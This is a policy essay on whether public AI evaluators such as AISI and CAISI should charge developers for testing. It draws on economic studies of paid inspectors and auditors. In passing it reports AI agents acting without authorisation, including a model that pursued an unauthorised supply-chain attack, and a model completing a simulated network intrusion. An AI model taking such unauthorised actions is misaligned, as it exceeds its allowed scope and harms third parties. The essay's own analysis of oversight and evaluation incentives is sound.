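A public body that sold tests would have advantages over the private evaluators it competed with. Taxpayers would have paid for its offices and early research, its testers could use secret information, and its reports would carry the government's name. Thurnherr and colleagues say one drawback of having public institutes build the tests themselves is that it doesn't encourage other evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an industry fee to give new private auditors reliable funding.

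Yet free public tests are even harder to compete with than cheap ones. A private evaluator that has to charge $500,000 loses more business to a public body that charges nothing than to one that also charges $500,000, so charging the full cost would make competition fairer than it is now. But a public body might come to rely on income from simple, profitable tests and keep running them after private companies had learned to do them well.

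Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies take a direct part in tests that involve national security, sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private companies, supervised by a public body, could check developers' management and security and run standard tests that require only ordinary access. Some of this cooperation has already been tried. Scale AI announced in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* that it would develop methods with the American institute and offer voluntary testing to "model builders of all sizes".

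Selling tests would create a further problem if CAISI also licensed private assessors, as the Great American AI Act draft proposed. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that CAISI could revoke a licence for failures of independence or outdated methods. CAISI might then revoke the licence of an assessor that competed with it for customers. It could avoid this conflict by not selling anything that its licensees sell.

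### The public's share of the bill

The public also benefits from testing, because officials learn about threats and other researchers can reuse the methods. Stein and colleagues propose that taxpayers pay part of the cost, a middle position between free tests and charging developers the full cost.

A supporter of charging could reply that protection from a danger somebody else created is not much of a benefit. Pedestrians do not pay for a lorry's brake test, although it makes them safer. This argument is persuasive for tests of a particular company's model, but less so for research that helps the government understand the whole industry. Developers could reasonably pay for examining their models, and taxpayers for new methods, secret work and studies of the industry. The costs would still be hard to divide, because testers often develop a method while examining a particular model.

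### If payment were compulsory

Sexton wants the United States to require a safety review before companies release their most powerful models. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar system based on how American officials approve aircraft designs. Under either plan, a developer that refused testing to avoid a fee would have to stay out of the American market. Britain would have less leverage because its market is smaller.

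A government could also make payment compulsory but keep testing voluntary. A developer would then save no money by refusing a test, so the fee would not discourage it from taking part. It could still withhold a model for other reasons, as Anthropic did in September.

Whether paid work would still displace research depends on what developers pay for. If they had to buy a test before every release, testers would have a queue of work they could not refuse. Sexton notes that companies release advanced models every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, so there would be constant pressure to put releases ahead of research. A levy would create less pressure because paying it would not entitle a company to a particular test.

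Compulsory fees would leave small developers worse off, because they could no longer decline to pay, and exemptions would matter more. Private evaluators would lose business if the law required a government test, but would gain business if it required developers to hire private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would. The argument that taxpayers should pay a share would be as strong as before.

Compulsory testing would also weaken the case for fees, because a fee cannot discourage unnecessary requests if the law requires every test. The arguments about risk and rising costs would remain, but a levy or a larger appropriation could also cover the rising costs. Sexton asks Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year for CAISI and does not propose testing fees.

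## How could a payment change what an evaluator finds?

A payment can affect an evaluation at every stage, from the developer's choice of evaluator to the publication of the report. Most of these effects do not require anyone to knowingly misreport or hide a result, though doing so makes the bias worse. Researchers have studied how strong such effects are through experiments on inspectors and auditors in other fields.

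### Before testing starts

A developer that can choose its evaluator can choose a lenient one. Suppose ten private evaluators are all honest but differ slightly in how much danger they think deserves a warning. For one borderline model, seven would issue a warning and three would not. A developer that has read their past reports can guess who the three are and hire one of them. That evaluator reports what it believes, but the developer has cut the chance of a warning from 70% to almost zero. Over several years, the lenient firms also win more business, and the others have to relax their standards or shrink.

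Even the developer may be sincere, since it can easily believe that the lenient evaluators are the ones who understand its product.

Reputation limits this kind of shopping around. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argue in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that companies with a better reputation for safety will probably find it easier to attract staff and customers. A clean report from an evaluator known to be lenient would do little for a company's reputation. But this limit only holds if outsiders can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones, which is hard when a report finds no problems.

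A developer that pays for a test can also decide what it covers and how long it lasts. It might pay for tests of a model's cyber skills but not its knowledge of biology, or for two weeks of work instead of six. AISI found in its research on longer runs that a model can fail a task on a small computing budget and solve it on a larger one. A shorter test can therefore miss a dangerous ability, even if everything in the report is accurate.

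A developer with nothing to hide may still want a short test so that it can meet a release date. A fee gives it another reason to keep the test short. If testing cost a hypothetical £50,000 a day, cutting a ten-day test to five days would save £250,000. An evaluator that charges nothing may also get too little time, because developers still decide what access to give and when. But that evaluator loses no income by insisting on more time or reporting that it did not get enough.

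### While testers work

Testers make many small decisions that have no obviously right answer, such as whether to try one more way around a safeguard or whether a partial success counts. An AISI test of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 shows how much discretion this gives them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the preview was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A tester could truthfully write that the model was the first to finish the attack, or that it had failed seven times out of ten. An evaluator hoping for another contract would have a reason to lead with the failures.

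The hope of repeat business mainly affects decisions such as how to word a finding or when to stop testing. A manager acts in bad faith if he tells a tester to soften a paragraph she knows is right. Perhaps more often, the tester convinces herself that the model has been tested fairly and stops a day early. Even if she never sees the contract, she might learn from her managers which customers matter.

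Staff can also come to see the developer's success as their own, whether or not they expect another payment. People who work closely with a developer's engineers for months learn to see problems as the engineers do, and take pride in the fixes that work. This can bias the whole evaluation, from the choice of tests to the wording of the conclusions, and the bias is hard to correct because the testers sincerely hold the views that cause it. Fees would probably strengthen this bias by making the developer a client whom staff are supposed to satisfy. Advising the developer on its safeguards would strengthen it further.

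Free testing also requires close contact between evaluators and companies, and both hire from the same small group of experts. The AI Security Institute advertises that its recruits include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It needs these recruits because few other people know how to test advanced models. However, some of them will have friends at the companies they examine or hope to work there again. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade, asked the government in 2026 whether it would review its rules on moves between senior public policy roles and major technology companies.

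### After the test

A developer that pays for a report may want some control over its publication. It can have good reasons, since a report containing a working attack on a safeguard would help criminals, and details of the model's design would help competitors. The contract might therefore let the developer read a draft, delay the report or veto it.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten models and finds serious problems in four. If developers veto three of the four unfavourable reports, the public sees seven reports, only one of them unfavourable. Serious problems then appear to affect about 14% of the models instead of 40%, although every published report is accurate. A developer that uses its veto to hide a danger is acting in bad faith, but the evaluator can contribute to this distortion just by signing a contract that allows the veto.

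With a public evaluation body, officials would presumably still read the unpublished reports, so the government could act on them. But customers, other researchers and legislators would have no way of knowing that any reports were missing.

### A worked example of dependence

If a few companies supply most of a body's income, its managers have to think about those companies when they plan the year, before any test begins. In an invented example, a public evaluation body has five customers, all AI developers, which each pay £6 million a year, for a total income of £30 million. If a harsh report on one developer's model raises the chance that the developer will leave from 5% to 25%, it lowers the body's expected annual income by £1.2 million.

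The expected loss is 20% of £6 million, or £1.2 million a year. If a developer that left stayed away for five years, the expected loss would total £6 million. The body would lose either nothing or a fifth of its income, and a manager who would have to dismiss a fifth of the staff may worry about that more than about a certain loss of £1.2 million a year.

The size of the problem depends on how many payers there are, what other income the body has, and whether the companies can stop paying:

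| Invented arrangement | One developer's share of total income | Expected yearly loss from a harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers each pay £6 million in fees | 20% | £1.2 million |
| Fifty developers each pay £600,000 in fees | 2% | £120,000 |
| Five developers each pay £6 million in fees, and taxpayers provide £66 million | About 6% | £1.2 million |
| Five developers each owe £6 million under a compulsory levy | 20% | Nil |

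Having fifty payers would solve much of the problem, but fewer than fifty developers build the most advanced models. An appropriation the size of AISI's would leave the evaluator's expected loss of fees unchanged but make it easier to absorb. A compulsory levy would remove the loss, because each developer would owe £6 million whatever the evaluator finds.

The risk of being found out weakens a body's incentive to soften its reports. Suppose a body would lose all £30 million of its income if the public discovered it had played down a real danger. Honesty would then be the better financial choice whenever leniency raised the chance of such a scandal by more than four percentage points, because the expected loss would exceed the £1.2 million gained by leniency. But managers may give more weight to losing a customer, which would affect the next budget, than to a scandal that might come years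 later, under different managers, or never.

### Why a monopoly solves only part of the problem

If a public body is the only evaluator, a developer cannot take a borderline model to a more lenient competitor, so the body has no need to relax its standards to compete. This is an advantage over a system in which developers choose and pay competing auditors.

A public evaluation body can depend on the developers it tests even if it has a monopoly. If it loses a leading developer, there are very few others to replace it, whereas a private auditor that loses one of several hundred clients can look for another. If the tests are voluntary, the developer can also choose not to be tested at all.

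AISI is not really a monopoly either, because developers can also go to CAISI, private evaluators or other governments. For example, The Next Web reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks. Officials in different countries want their own tests and might not accept anyone else's, but a developer that disliked one public body could still point to its work with another.

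### Access without fees

AISI appears to charge no fees, but it may still face these pressures because developers give it access to models that it could not easily buy. It lists "priority access to top models" among the resources that support its staff, alongside funding and computing power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI's way of working revolves around access before release, and that this access has been under threat.

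Much of AISI's standing comes from this access. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

The earlier arithmetic also applies to access. Suppose the five developers pay nothing but each supply an equal number of models. If a harsh report raises the chance that one of them will stop by 20 percentage points, the body's expected loss is 4% of its supply of models. A levy would not prevent this, since a company could keep paying it and withhold its next model.

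Developers have refused access before. In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release and called on the next government to name any company that had refused. Such publicity is one of the few penalties available when developers give access voluntarily.

An evaluator can avoid some of this dependence by testing products that are already on sale. The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. AISI can pay for ordinary use of many AI models after their release, just as anyone can buy a car. But it then could not give an early warning, would not get versions with weakened safeguards, and would miss models that never go on general sale.

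### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 was one of these. Anthropic released it to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Anthropic did give access to comparable American organisations.

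The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI as punishment for criticism. AISI had recently reported unauthorised behaviour by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, yet OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release that month. Anthropic also told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, which suggests that nationality mattered more than AISI's criticism.

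Anthropic did not explain its decision, but said it was working with the American government to widen access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It may have made the choice alone, guessed what Washington wanted or followed a request. British officials interpreted the decision as falling into line with the Trump administration.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, defended the institute's position in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models representing the industry's main advances. This is a reasonable defence of AISI's record, but a body that needs a developer's trust to do its work has a reason to avoid losing that trust, even if it charges no fee.

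### The White House request

The next dispute was over a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from AISI. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed American official said the aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

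The companies could in principle have refused this request, but they had already seen the government use compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the company cut off every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

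Two White House offices also asked OpenAI in June to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. After that, a developer had good reason to think that refusing a request might lead to an order. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that developers would need official approval for their lists of partners, though a White House official described participation as "voluntary".

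The government and the developer did not always want the same thing. In April, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies and organisations, and the White House opposed the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. A missing model is therefore not always evidence of what its developer thinks about outside testing.

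Other countries' institutes have the same weakness. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reported that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the American government to inform them earlier if it planned similar steps again.

### How AISI regained access

By 12 October the White House had reversed its decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, attributed the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan described several weeks of work with the American government and developers. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that work ran from a royal gathering of AI companies in Scotland to talks at the United Nations.

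The extent of the loss is still unclear. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and Narayan named only one of the models it was now testing. He also cautioned that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

If ministers have to negotiate for models, they may not want the AI Security Institute (AISI) to embarrass an American company just before the next round of talks. There is no sign that this has silenced AISI. On 23 October, eleven days after Narayan's announcement, it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software or services it relies on). This is good evidence that AISI can still criticise a developer whose models it needs, but it doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as a test nobody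 proposed or a warning somebody toned down.

Some critics want to make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth". A British law could stop a developer that wants to sell in Britain from withholding a model because it resented a report. The law would help much less against an American order to withhold the model, because the developer would have to break one country's law or leave the other's market. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

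### Political pressure on CAISI

Governments can also put pressure on their own evaluators. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

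CAISI's leadership was already unstable. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, so CAISI has no leader whose main job is to defend its work.

In August, members of Congress began to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Its freedom to publish had been in doubt since June, when the president signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI would probably continue its evaluations but that it was unclear whether it could share them with the public. Nobody has shown that a developer asked CAISI to stop publishing, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI that same month.

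The administration has kept other parts of its testing policy private too. Semafor reported that officials briefed invited companies on a new testing framework but did not publish it, which worried companies that had not been invited. A government that pays for the work itself can keep a report from the public, just as a developer's contract could.

Political pressure can also push towards alarming findings. The British prime minister has made AI safety a priority for the country's G20 presidency, and AISI is part of his office. In late 2026, 10 Downing Street announced that he had asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. The public gained useful information from this, but AISI's staff will know that a worrying letter is more useful than a reassuring one to a prime minister who is campaigning for an international agreement.

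Fees might make an evaluator more independent by giving it a second source of income. If ministers cut its budget after an unwelcome report, it could use developers' money to keep some of its testers. This would work best when the government and the developers wanted different things. If both wanted a report to stay private, as critics of the White House fear could happen at CAISI, relying on fees would add to the pressure not to publish. Ministers would also still appoint the evaluator's leaders and decide whether it could publish.

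## What do experiments show about who pays the inspector?

A developer that hires a private evaluator pays for the test, chooses who does it and can switch evaluators next time. If a public evaluation body with no competitors charged fees, the developer would still pay but could not choose or switch evaluators. Whether fees would bias the body's findings therefore depends on whether payment alone causes bias.

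Economists have studied inspectors in several industries, though none of the studies described here concerns AI. An assessor can be influenced by who pays it, by whether the assessed party chooses it (even if somebody else pays), and by how many assessors compete for the work. Most of the studies changed more than one of these at once.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test whether auditors would report more honestly under different incentives.

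Gujarat already had rules against collusion. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

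The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
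- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

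Under the old system, the colleges found about 56 of every 100 readings within the legal limit. The auditors reported 29 more, so they hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. Under the new system, auditors overstated compliance by only about 5 readings in 100, and false reports of compliance fell by around 80%.

Auditors under the old system also tended to choose numbers that would not attract attention. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

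Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new system, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. This makes it unlikely that the difference arose just because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at those in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this difference came from a few very dirty factories in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the same factories had records of violations.

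The dirtiest factories made almost all of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. In practice, the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a factory's electricity, mainly for the worst polluters, so a factory slightly over the limit risked less from an honest report.

### Why nobody can say which part of the package worked

Every factory in the new system received all the changes together, and 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The researchers also designed the changes to support one another. An auditor who received higher pay without any checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business, even with checks. Random assignment would do little if the fee was too low to cover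 real measurements.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Since all the auditors in the new system became eligible for bonuses at the same time, something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after the colleges checked one of their clients, which suggests that checks help by themselves.

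The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who pays, because it introduced payment from a central pool and random assignment together. It is strong evidence that auditors whom factories choose and pay can be badly biased, and that a government can fix most of the problem. But it doesn't show how much bias would remain if developers paid a public evaluation body and had no choice of evaluator.

The results also come from small and medium-sized factories in one Indian state over two years. Duflo and colleagues warned that over a longer period the people doing the checks might collude with the auditors. They roughly estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300 from cleaner air and water, but both figures rest on strong assumptions.

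### When S&P began charging bond issuers

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors for their ratings, then began charging issuers, the organisations that borrow the money. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). Between those years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

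Jiang and colleagues (2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but they rose and the difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. The comparison with Moody's helps to rule out changes in the economy as the cause, since these would have affected both agencies.

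S&P's ratings could have risen without becoming less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before, or issuers may have given it better information once they became its customers. But its ratings rose only for bonds with a larger conflict of interest, meaning those that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. Better information should have changed other ratings as well. Still, weaker borrowers may have had the most to gain from explaining their finances to an agency, so this pattern does not prove that the ratings became less accurate.

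Of the studies here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of paying, but it does not do so completely. The switch also turned issuers into customers who could refuse to buy another rating. The fees were not assigned at random, so anything else that changed at S&P in 1974 could also have affected the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) that points the same way. It compared ratings of the same companies by one agency that charged issuers and another that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake.

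Repeat business may add to the problem. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. Companies may have pressed the agencies for better ratings, or they may have learned over the years how to present themselves well. An evaluator that returns to the same few developers every year could face both problems, and changing who pays would do little about the second.

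### Evidence in favour of charging issuers

Investors can want generous ratings too. Some regulations require financial firms to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a firm that wants the higher returns on risky bonds benefits if an agency rates them as safe. In a working paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. This suggests that changing who pays may introduce a different bias, though it does not show that issuers' fees are harmless.

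The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage-backed investments at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this only shows that the agencies put the investments in roughly the right order, which an agency could do even if it rated every one of them two grades too high.

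For AI safety, measuring each model's risk accurately matters at least as much as ranking the models correctly. A report that correctly ranks one model as safer than another is of little use to a government if both are more dangerous than the evaluator admits.

### Private and state car inspectors in California

California requires most drivers to have their cars' emissions tested every two years. Private garages do the testing, and drivers choose and pay the garage. A garage can profit from failing a car, because the owner often has it repaired there, or from passing it, because a satisfied owner may come back.

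Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, used records of individual tests to see which of these incentives was stronger. For comparison, state officials stopped about 2,500 cars a year at random and tested them at the roadside. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2001) summarised the results and estimated that private inspectors had cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. They could do this, for example, by warming up the engine before the test or being less strict about the condition of the equipment.

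Garages had good reason to be lenient. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Hubbard estimated that if a firm failed one more car each month, it would eventually lose about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. An earlier version of the work, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, put the loss for an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month.

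The comparison with state officials does not separate the effects of drivers paying inspectors, drivers choosing inspectors, and inspectors competing for business, because none of these applied to the officials. The roadside tests also had no consequences for the driver. Some of the gap could have come from drivers preparing their cars for an inspection they knew was coming, which drivers stopped at random could not do.

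Differences between garages suggest that inspectors influenced the results. Chain stores failed more cars than independent garages did, and firms with more inspectors failed more than firms with fewer. Hubbard attributes this to inspectors in large firms gaining less personally when a customer returns. New-car dealers were no more lenient than state officials with recent models whose repairs were under warranty. Owners of those cars had no repair bill to avoid, so they had less reason to reward leniency.

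### Competing inspection stations in New York

New York State is a good place to study competition between emissions-testing stations because it fixes the price of a test, so stations can't win customers by charging less. The driver always chooses the station and pays. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 to see whether stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

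Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 with controls for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so an increase of 0.07 points meant that about one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. This is evidence against other explanations for higher pass rates in areas with many stations, such as mechanics learning tricks from one another.

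Bennett and colleagues also compared cars built before and after a change in the test rules. A mechanic can make a faulty car pass by erasing the fault codes from its computer, and this was easier with cars built before 2001 because the test allowed more missing data from them. Competition raised the pass rate for these older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. This suggests that competition led to improper passes mainly where the test was easiest to manipulate.

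The researchers did not choose where the stations opened, and they inferred leniency from pass rates without observing any cheating. But the results are consistent with each other, and they show that fixing the price does not remove the incentive to please customers. Fairly active enforcement did not remove it either. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

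Competition may have had a similar effect on bond ratings. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third agency entered the market. Issuers were already paying the established agencies, so the increase is better evidence about the effect of competition than about the effect of payment.

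Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* also suggests that car inspectors manipulate results, but it does not show why. When a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars that the change should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. It is unlikely that so many owners had repaired their cars that quickly.

American states organise testing differently, which should allow more direct comparisons of public and private testing. Pierce and Snyder counted 27 states that used many private firms, 11 that ran their own stations, one that used both and one that licensed a private monopoly. But simply comparing pass rates would be misleading, because these states also differ in their cars, climates and rules.

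### Paying, choosing and competing compared

| Study | Who paid | Who chose the assessor | Competition between assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Changed from the factory to a central pool | Changed from the factory to random assignment | Auditors could no longer compete for these factories; they also faced new checks and bonuses |
| Jiang and colleagues | Changed from investors to issuers | Issuers gained some choice by becoming customers | Not the subject of the comparison |
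| Hubbard | The driver, or the state in roadside tests | The driver, or the state in roadside tests | Many garages, or none in roadside tests |
| Bennett and colleagues | The driver in almost every case | The driver in almost every case | Varied with the number of nearby stations |
| Becker and Milbourn | Issuers | Issuers | Increased when a third agency entered |

Only the bond-rating study by Jiang and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of payment. The larger biases, in Gujarat and California, appeared where the assessed party paid the inspector, chose the inspector and could switch to another. These results therefore cannot be used to predict how much a testing fee alone would bias a public body's findings.

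### A single public AI evaluator

If developers had no other evaluator to use, a public evaluation body would avoid the pressure that Bennett and colleagues measured. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a monopoly can produce less corruption than two competing firms when customers want leniency. But the first competitor made the most difference in New York, so even one other evaluator that customers and governments accepted might restore much of that pressure.

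Under voluntary testing, a developer may also refuse an AISI or CAISI evaluation without penalty. The Gujarat factories were required to submit audits, and the regulator could close those that did not, although around 30% of the factories in the study still failed to submit one in a given year.

The bond-rating evidence is the most worrying for a public monopoly, because S&P's ratings changed most where the fees were large or the borrowers were weak. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent case would be a major developer with a borderline model. Unlike S&P, however, a public body under cost recovery has no profits to keep.

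Paying testers fixed salaries would help less than it might seem. Inspectors in New York received almost all their pay as hourly wages and seldom took bribes, yet their stations became more lenient as competition increased. Bennett and colleagues also cite evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new employer. A tester whose pay is safe may likewise follow the habits of an organisation worried about its income.

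None of these studies tested what happens when a monopoly sets its own price. In Gujarat, competition pushed prices below the cost of honest work. A single public evaluator could avoid this by charging enough to do the tests properly, but it might also charge too much, add unnecessary tests or offer a discount to a developer it was afraid of losing. A published flat fee would make discounts harder, but New York's experience suggests the evaluator could still be lenient in other ways.

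Independent checks would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories. The colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. A second team could rerun an automated AI test if the developer kept the same model version available, but two honest teams might still disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate. Paying testers for accuracy would be even harder because it requires an agreed right answer. AI evaluations also leave testers much more discretion than smoke measurements do, and in New York leniency increased most where the tests were easiest to manipulate.

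Even an honest AI report might change less than an honest pollution report did in Gujarat. The worst polluters there cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down, whereas AISI and CAISI can't penalise a developer for a bad result. Protecting the findings from bias will not make the models safer unless somebody else acts on those findings.

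## Is selling advice riskier than selling tests?

When a test finds a problem, AISI and CAISI can tell the developer how to fix it. Developers might pay well for this advice, and it could do more for safety than the test report, but it is riskier to sell than a test. Selling either one gives an evaluation body a financial reason to please its customers. A body that gives advice may also have to judge its own work later, even if it doesn't charge for the advice.

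### From explaining a test to designing a safeguard

An advisory service is any help that a developer can use to change its model, its safeguards or its plans. Suppose a developer is building a filter to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. A public evaluation body could contribute a little or a lot:

- It explains how it tests filters of this type and answers questions about the method.
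- Before a test, it tells the developer what to supply, such as a version of the model with the filter switched off.
- After the test, it reports a weakness. The filter might check each message separately and miss a dangerous request that a user spreads over ten messages.
- It recommends a repair, such as a filter that reads the whole conversation.
- It designs the new filter for a fee, choosing the training examples and the level of suspicion at which the filter blocks a request.

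A report of a weakness often suggests how to fix it, but the developer still has to choose a fix, build it and check that it works. If the developer buys a finished design instead, the evaluator makes most of those decisions.

### How evaluators end up judging their own work

Self-review happens when a developer follows someone's advice and the adviser or a colleague then evaluates the result. For example, an engineer at the evaluation body recommends the whole-conversation filter in March, the developer installs it in May, and the engineer tests it in July.

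She has already thought about how people might attack this filter and will probably test it with the same attacks, so she could miss the same flaw twice. She may also find it hard to admit that her advice was poor. If she does report a failure, the developer can reply that it did exactly what her organisation recommended.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models shared blind spots in AI systems that audit other AI systems. Two systems built on the same model tend to miss the same faults, which the paper represents as a correlation, ρ, between 0 and 1. The idea also works for people. If an adviser misses a flaw with probability p_A and a tester misses it with probability p_B, the chance that both miss it is:

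p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose the adviser and the tester each miss 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 4% of the flaws get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 12% do. If one person does both jobs and has learned nothing in between, ρ is 1 and 20% get through, so the test adds no protection.

A tester who didn't give the advice would bring fresh ideas and have less pride at stake. But she would still work for the organisation that gave it, and a bad result would embarrass her employer. Some rules therefore only require different people to advise and test, while others ban the organisation from doing both.

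The same paper grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, and the highest is for an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. AISI meets part of the highest standard because taxpayers fund it, but it has no enforceable rights of access. If it tested a safeguard it had designed, the test would be close to self-review, whoever paid for it.

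### What auditors may not do for their clients

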